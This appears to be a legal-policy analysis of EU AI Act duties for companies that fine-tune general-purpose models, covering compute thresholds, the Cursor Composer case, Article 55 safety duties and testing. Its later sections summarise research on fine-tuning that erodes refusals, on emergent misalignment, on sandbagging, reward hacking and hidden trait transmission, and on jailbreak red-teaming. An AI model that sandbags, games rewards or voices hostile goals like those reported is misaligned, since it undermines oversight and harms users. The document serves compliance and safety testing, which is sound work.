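The Commission's 30% margin of error for a single compute estimate produces a much wider margin for the ratio of two estimates. Suppose a company calculates a share of 0.30. If the true compute of the modification is 30% higher than estimated and that of the original model is 30% lower, the true share is 0.30 × 1.3 / 0.7, or 0.56. If the errors are reversed, it is 0.16. The true share is certain to be on the same side of one third as the calculated share only if the calculated share is below 0.18 or above 0.62.

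Even the 38% in the main example's 6-trillion-token case is inside this range. In practice the errors are often much smaller, because some of them cancel. If a company uses the same formula for both amounts of compute, any error in P affects both equally, so the ratio depends only on the token counts, which developers usually know well. The errors don't cancel if the fine-tuner estimates its own compute from chip hours and a guessed utilisation, but the original model's compute from 6PD.

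The Commission asks for a company's best judgement and does not require it to assume the worst case, so a documented estimate of 0.30 is acceptable. If one method gave 0.36 and the company switched to another because it gave 0.30, the result would be hard to describe as best judgement.

### A real case: Cursor's Composer models

When the European Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, it expected few modifications to pass the one-third criterion, but one passed it by a wide margin eight months later.

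Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released the model Composer 2 in March 2026. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor continued pre-training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a large dataset of mostly code, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor did not confirm that it had used Kimi K2.5 until users noticed references to it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then said that Kimi K2.5 accounted for only about 25% of the finished model's compute and Cursor's own training for the rest.

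If so, Cursor added about three times the compute of the original, nine times what the criterion requires. Robinson's figure is imprecise and may include compute that the Commission would leave out, such as that used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning. But to get below a third, Cursor would have to exclude almost 90% of what it added. Even with the 30% margins applied to both estimates, the added compute would be at least 1.6 times the original.

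The base was probably not a systemic-risk model, at least on compute. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion training tokens for its predecessor, K2, and AgentWiki, a wiki, gives 15 trillion for K2.5. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on those 15 trillion tokens on top of K2's 15.5 trillion, the formula gives 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot's reinforcement learning and private synthetic data would have to add another 70% to reach 10^25. (Using total instead of active parameters would wrongly give 1.9 × 10^26.) The Commission could still designate the model as systemic-risk on other grounds.

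Cursor's own training of Composer 2 used about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP (three times 5.9 × 10^24), which appears to exceed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. The guidelines discuss companies that fine-tune systemic-risk models but don't mention companies whose fine-tuning turns a smaller model into one. However, the Act's presumption covers any general-purpose model above the threshold, and a provider that starts from existing weights has to count the compute used to train them. If Cursor supplies Composer 2 in the EU, it therefore looks like the provider of a model that the Act presumes to have high-impact capabilities.

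Cursor's best defence would be that Composer 2 is too specialised in coding to be a general-purpose model, but this argument would be difficult to win. The Commission counts code as text, and Composer 2 also searches the web, answers questions and writes plans. A model that could only complete lines of code might well fall outside the definition.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the next version, which was built on the same Kimi base with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, Cursor put 85% of the compute into its own training. That is between five and six times the remaining 15% used for the base.

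Cursor may not remain a fine-tuner for long. When it released Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, and a company that trains a model from scratch is an original provider. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, which already offers Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceXAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). By November 2026, Cursor was considering dropping Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*).

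### Which open-weight models exceed 10^25 FLOP

To check whether it is working on a systemic-risk model, a fine-tuner can rearrange the formula to calculate how many training tokens would take the model past 10^25 FLOP.

| Open-weight model | Parameters active per token | Tokens needed to pass 10^25 | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 4.1 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
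| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 32 billion | 52 trillion | about 30 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 34 trillion | uncertain |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 16 trillion | uncertain |

Of the 2026 models, Kimi K3 is the clearest case of one that passes 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot released its weights in late July, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model architectures, describes it as the largest open-weight release up to then. K3 passes the threshold if Moonshot used more than 16 trillion tokens, which it almost certainly did, since it had already used about 15.5 trillion for K2 and roughly twice that for K2.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro would need more than 34 trillion tokens, which is possible but not safe to assume.

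Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, is harder to classify. Constantin (2026) argues in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the Act's open-source exemption rewards Meta for releasing this model's weights while keeping its stronger Muse Wonder closed. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so the argument holds only if Muse Spark Open is not one.

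Kimi K3's size makes the one-third criterion harder to meet. A company that gave K3 as much additional compute as Cursor gave K2.5 would still meet it, unless Moonshot had trained K3 on more than about 84 trillion tokens.

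## Which duties follow, and whether they cover the whole model

A fine-tuner that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model takes on duties under each of Articles 52 to 55. The paperwork is fairly light because the Commission only requires the fine-tuner to document what it changed. The Commission has been much less clear about the safety duties, which are more expensive.

The table combines the text of the Act, as Hannes Snellman reproduces it, with the European Commission's guidelines.

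| Duty | Article | What the fine-tuner must do | Do the guidelines limit it to the modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 52(1) | Tell the Commission within two weeks | No |
| Technical documentation | 53(1)(a) | Keep a file for the AI Office and national authorities | Yes |
| Information for system builders | 53(1)(b) | Explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it | Yes |
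| Copyright policy | 53(1)(c) | Respect rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining | Yes, to the new data |
| Training-data summary | 53(1)(d) | Publish it on the AI Office's template | Yes, to the new data |
| EU representative | 54 | Appoint one before release, if based outside the EU | No |
| Evaluation | 55(1)(a) | Test the model, including by adversarial testing | Not stated |
| Risk work | 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Not stated |
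| Incident reporting | 55(1)(c) | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Not stated |
| Cybersecurity | 55(1)(d) | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Not stated |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical documentation includes the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. A company that trains Llama 3.1 405B on 6 trillion more tokens, using 38% of the original compute, has to describe those tokens and what it did with them, but it can leave documentation of the original 15.6 trillion to Meta. Its copyright policy also only has to cover the data used in the modification. The public summary can list the main datasets and describe the rest in a short narrative, and the AI Office will not check it work by work.

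The EU representative must verify that the provider has met its duties under Articles 53 and 55, and keep the technical documentation for ten years after the model's release. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why. A fine-tuner from outside the EU will therefore have to convince its representative that it has understood Article 55 correctly, possibly long before the AI Office asks.

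### When and how to notify

The two-week notification period starts when the model meets the requirement or when the company learns that it will. Training on this scale takes planning, so the European Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. For a fine-tuner, the period probably starts when it commits to a run that will use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Llama run above would take about 34 days on 10,000 chips, so the notification would be due before the training ended.

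In its notification, the company must state the amount of compute that triggered the notification, to two significant figures, and describe how it estimated that amount. If a company does not notify the Commission when it should, the Commission can still designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the company. The systemic-risk duties then apply from when the model met the requirement.

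Whether a fine-tuner must notify is less clear if it becomes a provider without using much compute, for example by training a model on unpublished pathogen data. The Commission lists only two triggers for notification, the 10^25 FLOP threshold and the one-third criterion, and both are based on compute. Yet it also says that anyone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must notify. The two statements are usually compatible, because a model's cumulative compute includes the compute used to train the original model, so if the original exceeded 10^25 FLOP, every fine-tuned version does too. They conflict only if the original used less compute and the Commission designated it for other reasons.

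### The open-source exemption

The exemption for free and open-source models removes the duties to prepare technical documentation, give information to system builders and appoint an EU representative. Providers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, the provider must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model without paying, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The European Commission excludes licences that allow only research use and those that require extra permission above a certain number of users. It also excludes models available only on the provider's own paid or advertising-funded platform. The exemption depends on how the fine-tuner releases its own version, so a company that downloads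 an open model, fine-tunes it and sells access to the result doesn't qualify.

A company that takes a smaller open model past 10^25 FLOP, as Cursor appears to have done with Kimi K2.5, would lose the open-model exemption, which does not cover systemic-risk models. Recital 109 assumes that the fine-tuner can add to "already existing technical documentation", but if the original provider was exempt, it may never have written any. The fine-tuner could still limit its own file to the modification, which would leave the AI Office with a description of the changes but not of the original model.

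### What the Commission has said about the safety duties

In its guidelines, the European Commission quotes recital 109 and says that fine-tuners of general-purpose models need only cover their modification in the Article 53 documents. It also says that fine-tuners of systemic-risk models must comply with the systemic-risk duties, but it doesn't mention recital 109 or any limit in that passage.

In its FAQ, the European Commission writes that it "further limits obligations for significant modifications to documenting the modification itself". This is much more likely to limit how much a fine-tuner must document than to remove all its other duties, because the same sentence contrasts it with "full documentation of the entire model". The Commission is also unlikely to have used a sentence about documentation to exempt companies from safety testing, even when they spend millions retraining a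 systemic-risk model.

Lawyers have repeated both versions, sometimes at the same firm. Orrick's August 2025 summary, *EU Commission*, says that a fine-tuner's duties are limited to the modification and makes no exception for systemic risk. A month later, Orrick's note on downstream modification applied the limit only to Article 53. The AI Office has since published another FAQ. CADE's news summary of it, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, says that duties may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system. That is compatible with a sliding scale, but it doesn't settle how a duty to test a model would be reduced.

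### Three ways to read Article 55

Suppose the Llama company's new data is mostly chemistry and biology, and the model's hacking ability stays about the same. Article 55 could mean any of the following:

- **Whole model:** The company does all the safety work itself, as if it had trained the model from scratch, including on hacking.
- **Change only:** The company deals with the risks its training created or increased. Hacking remains Meta's responsibility.
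- **Whole model, shared evidence:** The company is responsible for hacking too, but it can use Meta's test results if it shows that they still apply.

Lawyers usually interpret EU rules by their wording, context and purpose. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses these methods and also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should work in practice.

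#### Wording and context

The wording weighs against the change-only reading. Recital 109 limits "the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models", which is the exact title of Article 53. The title of Article 55 adds "with systemic risk", and Recital 114 describes the systemic-risk duties as additional to those of ordinary model providers. A fine-tuner can fairly reply that a provider of a systemic-risk model is still a provider of a general-purpose model, and that Recital 109 mentions documentation only as an example. But Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate and protect the model, with no exception for the parts someone else trained, and a recital can't add one.

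According to Hacker and Holweg, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, but doesn't make the company liable for defects outside the part it altered. That limit is in an article of the directive. The AI Act has nothing similar for models.

#### Purpose, and why risk is hard to divide

The purpose of the rule favors the change-only reading, at least at first. The European Commission applies Article 55 to fine-tuners because the original provider can't foresee the change in risk. If the problem is that unforeseen change, assessing the change should be enough.

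The effect of a change depends on what the model could already do. If an attack has five independent steps and the original model gets a user through each one 60% of the time, the user completes the attack about 8% of the time (0.6^5). Fine-tuning that raises each step to 80% increases this to 33%. If the original had managed only 10% per step, the same 20-point improvement, to 30%, would have given the user only a 0.2% chance of completing the attack. The fine-tuner can't tell which case applies by examining only its own changes, so it has to test the complete model, and preferably the original as well.

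So the change-only reading wouldn't reduce testing much. It would mainly excuse the fine-tuner from mitigating inherited risks, and that could do real damage. An original provider may control some risks outside the weights, for example by filtering requests and watching for suspicious accounts on its own servers. A fine-tuner that licenses the weights and runs the model itself doesn't get these protections, so it may offer the same dangerous capability with fewer safeguards, even if its training never affected that capability.

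The other duties are also awkward to divide. After a serious incident, the fine-tuner would have to find out whether its own training was the cause before it knew whether to report, but the Act requires a report without undue delay. Security is hard to divide because anyone who steals the modified weights also gets the original developer's work. It is easier if the original model is free to download and the modification is a separate adapter, because there is no point in protecting weights that are already public.

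The change-only reading also depends on someone else having assessed the original model. That assessment may not exist if the original was below the systemic-risk threshold, or if its provider still has until 2027 to comply.

#### Proportionality

The whole-model reading can be wasteful. If the original provider has thoroughly tested some aspect of the model and the fine-tuner can show that this aspect hasn't changed, repeating every test costs money and gives the AI Office no new information. A company that passes the one-third criterion with Llama 3.1 405B has spent at least $14 million on compute and can presumably pay for some tests, but a start-up that became a provider by training on a few thousand examples may not be able to.

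Recital 109 already gives small companies some flexibility by calling for simpler ways to comply, and the European Commission adds that risk measures should be proportionate to the systemic risks. A small company could use this to justify a narrower set of tests without claiming that another company is responsible for part of its model.

The shared-evidence reading deals with the waste more directly and fits the text reasonably well. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, but it doesn't say that all the evidence must be new. Recital 114 mentions independent external testing and cooperation with others along the value chain. If a fine-tuner used Meta's hacking results and added new biology tests, its approach would resemble what recital 109 recommends for documentation, and it would still be responsible for the whole model.

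The shared-evidence reading has two practical problems. The original provider has no duty to share its results, and Orrick points out that the fine-tuner owes it no information under the Act either, so sharing in either direction depends on their contract. Old results also become less useful as the modification grows. The Commission expects the systemic risk to be significantly different above the one-third threshold, so a fine-tuner that exceeds it will often have to redo most of the work. The shared-evidence reading would help most with smaller modifications that make the fine-tuner a provider for other reasons.

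It is still the most sensible of the three. The Commission hasn't explicitly endorsed it in the guidelines, so a fine-tuner that plans to rely heavily on old results should ask the AI Office first.

### Hacker and Holweg's position

Hacker and Holweg think that a fine-tuner that makes a substantial modification takes on all provider duties, except that Article 55 applies only if the changed behaviour relates to systemic risk. In their view, any other significant change in a risk relevant under the Act triggers only Articles 53 and 54. In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then generates a false claim that a real person committed a crime. They would apply Articles 53 and 54 to that company but leave open whether such errors could ever amount to systemic risk.

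This condition suited the separate thresholds in the April 2025 draft, which Hacker and Holweg were writing about, but it doesn't fit the final guidelines. Under the final guidelines, the new provider of a modified systemic-risk model owes both sets of duties, even if the modification only improved the model's knowledge of literature. Hacker and Holweg's version would be less demanding for that company, although the company would need to test the model fairly thoroughly to know that its systemic risk hadn't changed.

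They also propose adding a middle category to the law, which they say currently treats a company as either entirely a new provider or not one at all. Companies that make substantial modifications would do proportionate risk evaluations before release to check whether the changes significantly alter the model's risks. This is close to the change-only reading. Since they propose it as a reform, they seem not to find it in the present Act, although they write elsewhere that a fine-tuner may become a provider "with respect to the changes it made".

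### Contesting the classification

A fine-tuner can avoid the Article 55 duties by persuading the Commission that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. Article 52(2) lets it send its arguments with the notification. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls the procedure for this a key contribution of the final guidelines.

The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities because it performs well below the most advanced models. The European Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results. It also strongly advises companies to send details such as the number of parameters, training techniques and tools they expect the model to use. The arguments have to call the presumption "manifestly" into question, so mixed benchmark scores probably won't be enough.

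Fine-tuners of older models may have a decent case. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and those have improved a lot since Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Training Llama 3.1 405B on 6 trillion more tokens would bring its cumulative compute to about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. But that is still about five times the Act's threshold, and the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds it.

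Hacker and Holweg would reject this argument. They think "most advanced" should refer to a fairly stable level, because a model doesn't become safer when somebody releases a better one. They have a point about the risk, but the Commission lets the level rise as the most advanced models improve.

A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Existing or planned safeguards don't count as such a reason, because the model still poses the risks. Otherwise, a company could install a filter, leave the systemic-risk class and then have no duty to check whether the filter still worked.

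A company that fine-tunes a model to refuse questions about pathogens adds a safeguard. Removing the knowledge altogether changes the model's capabilities, but the model may still match the most advanced ones at everything else and remain in the systemic-risk class.

Contesting the classification doesn't suspend any duties. If the Commission intends to reject the company's arguments, it sends a draft decision and gives the company a chance to respond. After a rejection, the duties apply from when the model first met the requirement, so a company that stopped testing while it waited would have been in breach throughout that time. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the company of its decision. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, as they could well do after another large round of training.

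When the Commission itself has designated a model as posing systemic risk, the original provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment. A company that fine-tunes the model can apparently contest the modified model's status at once, because the Commission presumes that it has high-impact capabilities instead of designating it again. That presumption is open to challenge if the original model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, since the Act presumes high-impact capabilities only above that amount.

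### Modifying a model released before August 2025

Article 111(3) gives providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this extension to such a model's whole lifecycle, so Meta could train Llama 3.1 405B further in 2026 and keep the 2027 deadline.

Another company that does the same training and becomes a provider almost certainly can't delay compliance. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, treats the fine-tuner as the provider of a separate model. If that model first reaches the EU market in 2026, its provider must comply immediately. For example, Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains that the training-data summary is due on release.

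A fine-tuner can't be the provider of its modified model and also keep the old model's deadline by arguing that the two are the same model. The Act defines placing on the market as the *first* time a company makes a model available in the EU. If the modified version were still the old model, Meta would already have placed it on the market, and the fine-tuner wouldn't be its provider.

A fine-tuner that released its own version before 2 August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, and its later updates to that version should fall under the same extension.

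Until August 2027, a fine-tuner may have to meet the duties for a modified model before the original provider has to meet them for the original. It may find no documentation to add to and no risk assessment to reuse, which makes the shared-evidence approach much less useful for these models. Waiting for the original provider to comply would be risky. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules.

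## Testing and red-teaming a fine-tuned model

A fine-tuner that has to evaluate its model under Article 55 must first decide how far to trust the original provider's tests of the original model. Experiments since 2023 suggest that results on refusals and general behaviour carry over poorly to the fine-tuned model, even when the new training data is harmless. Results on capabilities probably carry over better, at least in fields that the new data doesn't cover.

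### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Near the end of a model's training, developers usually teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and later training can undo this. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories of prohibited use, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the share of answers graded 5.

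| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Safety fell much more in some categories than in others, so a tolerable average can hide a serious failure in one category. Training settings that made larger updates to the weights generally reduced safety more, so two companies could fine-tune the same model on the same data and end up with different levels of safety.

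These models are old, and most of the 330 requests concern everyday misuse, not systemic risk. But newer experiments have mostly had similar results. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 100 harmless examples could make refusals collapse while the model's general usefulness fell only mildly. A company that checks only whether its product still works well would probably not notice. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data did fairly modest damage, but that some data with no harmful content did a lot. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to audio models. Removing a model's refusals on purpose is cheap, as the many "uncensored" versions of open models show.

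Researchers still disagree about the cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and that it depends on a small share of the weights. If either is right, further training on almost any data could disturb the effects of safety training.

All these experiments used tiny amounts of data compared with the 6 trillion tokens, mostly chemistry and biology, that the company fine-tuning Llama adds in the main example. Continued pre-training on that much data would probably overwrite much of what the model learned from Meta's chat training, and the company would have to redo the instruction and safety training. Meta's refusal results would then be almost no evidence of how the finished model behaves.

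### Narrow data can change behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model misaligned on unrelated topics, and refusal tests can miss this. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security flaws. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

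The team first reported this effect, which it calls emergent misalignment, in February 2025, and the journal version followed in January 2026. In one control experiment, the researchers used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it explicitly, for instance for teaching, and the broad misalignment didn't appear. They concluded that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. The misaligned models still typically refused openly harmful requests, so a company that ran only refusal tests could have missed the misalignment.

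The journal version adds that misalignment was stronger when the test questions resembled the training data in format, and that asking for answers formatted as code revealed misalignment in some models that had shown none before. Stopping the training early was not a simple fix.

Few companies would deliberately train on insecure code, but the same result can arise in more ordinary ways. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists accidental contamination of the training data and reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in reinforcement learning by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Training on bad advice can also cause it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Betley and colleagues cite similar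 results for bad medical advice, which a carelessly compiled biology dataset could easily contain.

Betley and colleagues report another team's finding that insecure code had to make up at least 75% of a mixed dataset to cause the effect, so scattered bad examples in 6 trillion tokens might do nothing. But dilution may only hide the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting the bad data, or training on harmless data afterwards, made the model pass generic tests, but it still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training context.

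Filtering the training data can leave risks in place, especially when a fine-tuner uses text generated by another model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences from a misaligned model could pass on the misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

The relevance of these findings to systemic risk is less certain. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict real harm, and a model's statement that AI should enslave humans doesn't show that the model could bring this about. Still, misalignment is one possible source of a loss of human control, and the original provider's tests can't show whether someone else's later training has introduced it.

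### How much capability fine-tuning can add

Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make them through further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the tests, which assumed an attacker with good reinforcement learning infrastructure and a compute budget in the millions of dollars. OpenAI trained two versions of the larger gpt-oss model, one to be as capable as possible in biology and the other in hacking. It then compared both with its own o3 and, in biology, with the best open-weight models of the time.

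The training substantially improved the model's biology results, partly because the model no longer refused requests and partly because it had become more capable. It still scored below o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. In external tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The model barely improved at hacking, and it failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints, mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches.

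This is the best public example of worst-case testing, and it shows how much the effect of fine-tuning can vary between fields. It doesn't show that fine-tuning adds little to hacking ability in general, because a stronger original model might not have the weaknesses that limited this one. Some of the tests had margins of error several points wide. OpenAI also gave the competing open models no comparable training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. OpenAI used extra reinforcement learning, while the Llama company would continue pre-training on a vast new body of text. Wallace and colleagues suggest that additional pre-training might raise dangerous capabilities further, since many depend on knowledge.

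### Choosing which risks to test

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns Article 55's brief duty to evaluate into a procedure. It was written with large developers in mind. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would owe the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the relevant part. But the Code is the most detailed official description of good testing, so a fine-tuner would be wise to use it even without signing.

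A company that follows the Code has to assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including making weapons easier for people with little expertise to obtain;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure;
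- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for any other risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. The Llama company might consider a person with little laboratory experience who uses the model to solve problems that would otherwise have stopped them. It should test that scenario with practical troubleshooting tasks, because a quiz on textbook biology would not show whether the model can help solve such problems.

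The list includes all four risks regardless of what the fine-tuner trained the model on. A company that signs the Code therefore has little room to rely on the change-only reading of Article 55, under which the Llama company could leave hacking risks to Meta. The Code allows a lighter process for models that are about as safe as one already assessed, but a company also has to gather evidence to use it.

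### What the fine-tuner can reuse

The Act does not clearly oblige the original provider to share its red-team results with a fine-tuner, who would want to start from them. According to the European Commission's general FAQ, companies that build a model into their systems must receive information on its intended tasks, technical specifications and integration, and on the data used to train and test it, but the list does not include red-team results. The original provider gives the fuller technical file to the AI Office on request. If it follows the Code, it also gives the AI Office a detailed safety report, but it has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

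The Code encourages original providers to cooperate with fine-tuners and mentions agreements to share information, so a fine-tuner's best chance of getting the original provider's test results is through its licence contract. It should ask for them before training starts, when it can still choose a different model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that fine-tuners may be unable to identify the risks of their changes without enough access to, or information about, the underlying model.

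If the fine-tuner does get the results, its full assessment under the Code need not repeat parts of "the model's previous systemic risk assessments that are still appropriate". Read strictly, this covers only earlier assessments of the same model, which excludes those of the original model because a fine-tuned version with a new provider is a new model. A recital in the Code is broader and covers any assessment that is still appropriate to the model's risks. The broader reading makes more sense, because the rule is meant to avoid needless repetition. Under either wording, the fine-tuner has to show that the earlier evidence is still appropriate.

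| Evidence from the original provider | Can the fine-tuner reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | Yes, after adding what the new training makes possible |
| Test questions and scores of human experts | Yes, unless the questions were in the new training data |
| A finding that the original had a dangerous capability | Yes, by assuming that the modified model still has it |
| A finding that the original lacked one | Only after a check, and not in fields close to the new data |
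| Refusal rates, red-team results and tests of misaligned behaviour | No, rerun them |

The third and fourth rows differ because a fine-tuner that wrongly assumes a danger is still present wastes some effort on safeguards, while one that wrongly assumes a danger is still absent may release the model without safeguards against it.

Reusing existing tests mainly saves the fine-tuner the work of designing new ones. A test that was state of the art when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B may not be now, and showing that a capability has stayed the same can take more test runs than spotting a large change.

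### Testing the two models side by side

The most informative comparison is between the original and modified models on the same tests. Because Meta has published the weights, the Llama company can test both models itself, without Meta's results. It should keep everything except the model constant, including the tools, number of attempts, grading and system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). In experiments by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate before any fine-tuning was 5.5% with one system prompt and 4.5% with another.

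Hacker and Holweg also recommend keeping a copy of the original model, because running a harmful request on both versions helps show which company's training caused the harm. They propose that the original provider test its model in general conditions and the fine-tuner test its version in the intended setting. This division works for ordinary product failures, such as a chatbot that discriminates between insurance customers, but it is too narrow for systemic risks, because someone who wants help with a weapon will not keep to the intended setting.

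### Eliciting full capability

A model often scores below its real ability because it refuses, lacks a useful tool or runs out of time. Elicitation means removing such obstacles. The European Commission's Code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include better prompts, more computation per answer, additional tools and fine-tuning for the test. Testers must match the elicitation that people in the risk scenario could achieve. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model underperforms because it detects that someone is testing it.

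In the gpt-oss study, the release version of the model scored 0 on a set of free-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The version that OpenAI had trained for biology beat the human expert baseline on the same questions. The first score reflects the model's safeguards and the second its abilities, so a company that confused them would badly underestimate the risk.

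The amount of elicitation needed depends largely on how the company releases its model. If it publishes the weights, an attacker can train the model further, so the company should do the same in its tests, roughly as OpenAI did. If it sells access through its own servers and doesn't offer fine-tuning, it may be enough to test with skilled prompting, good tools and many attempts, as long as nobody steals the weights.

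Testers should decide separately how many attempts the model gets at each task. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares company practice with the Code, mentions biology results in which a task counts as a success if any of five attempts works. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching public code for vulnerabilities might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could not.

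### Red-teaming the finished model

Once the company knows what the model can do without safeguards, it has to test whether the safeguards work. Red-teamers should attack the version that customers will use, with its search tool, code tool, filters and system prompt. Tools can turn a harmless answer into a harmful action, and a filter that blocks a dangerous request in one message may miss the same request spread over several.

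Under the Code, these tests should include adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking (prompts written to get round the safeguards), and should be more thorough the more the company relies on a particular safeguard. The Code also requires some open-ended testing, without questions fixed in advance. Open-ended testing suits a fine-tuned model because a fixed test can only find problems that somebody expected. The red team should therefore know what the new training data contained and spend part of its time on prompts that resemble it.

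Tests have to cover every modality relevant to the risk, whether text, images, audio or video. A company that fine-tunes a model only on text can't assume that the model's spoken answers are as safe as before.

### Staff, access and outside evaluators

Evaluators need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code lists three indications of this expertise: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a widely used or peer-reviewed evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. The Llama company probably has biologists already, because it needed them to select its data, but it may have nobody who knows much about hacking or manipulation.

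Evaluators need enough time, computing power and engineering support. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Evaluators should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's internal calculations and written reasoning.

The Code also requires evaluations by qualified, independent outsiders. A company can do without them if its model qualifies for the lighter route, or if it searched early (for instance, through a public call open for 20 business days) and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help.

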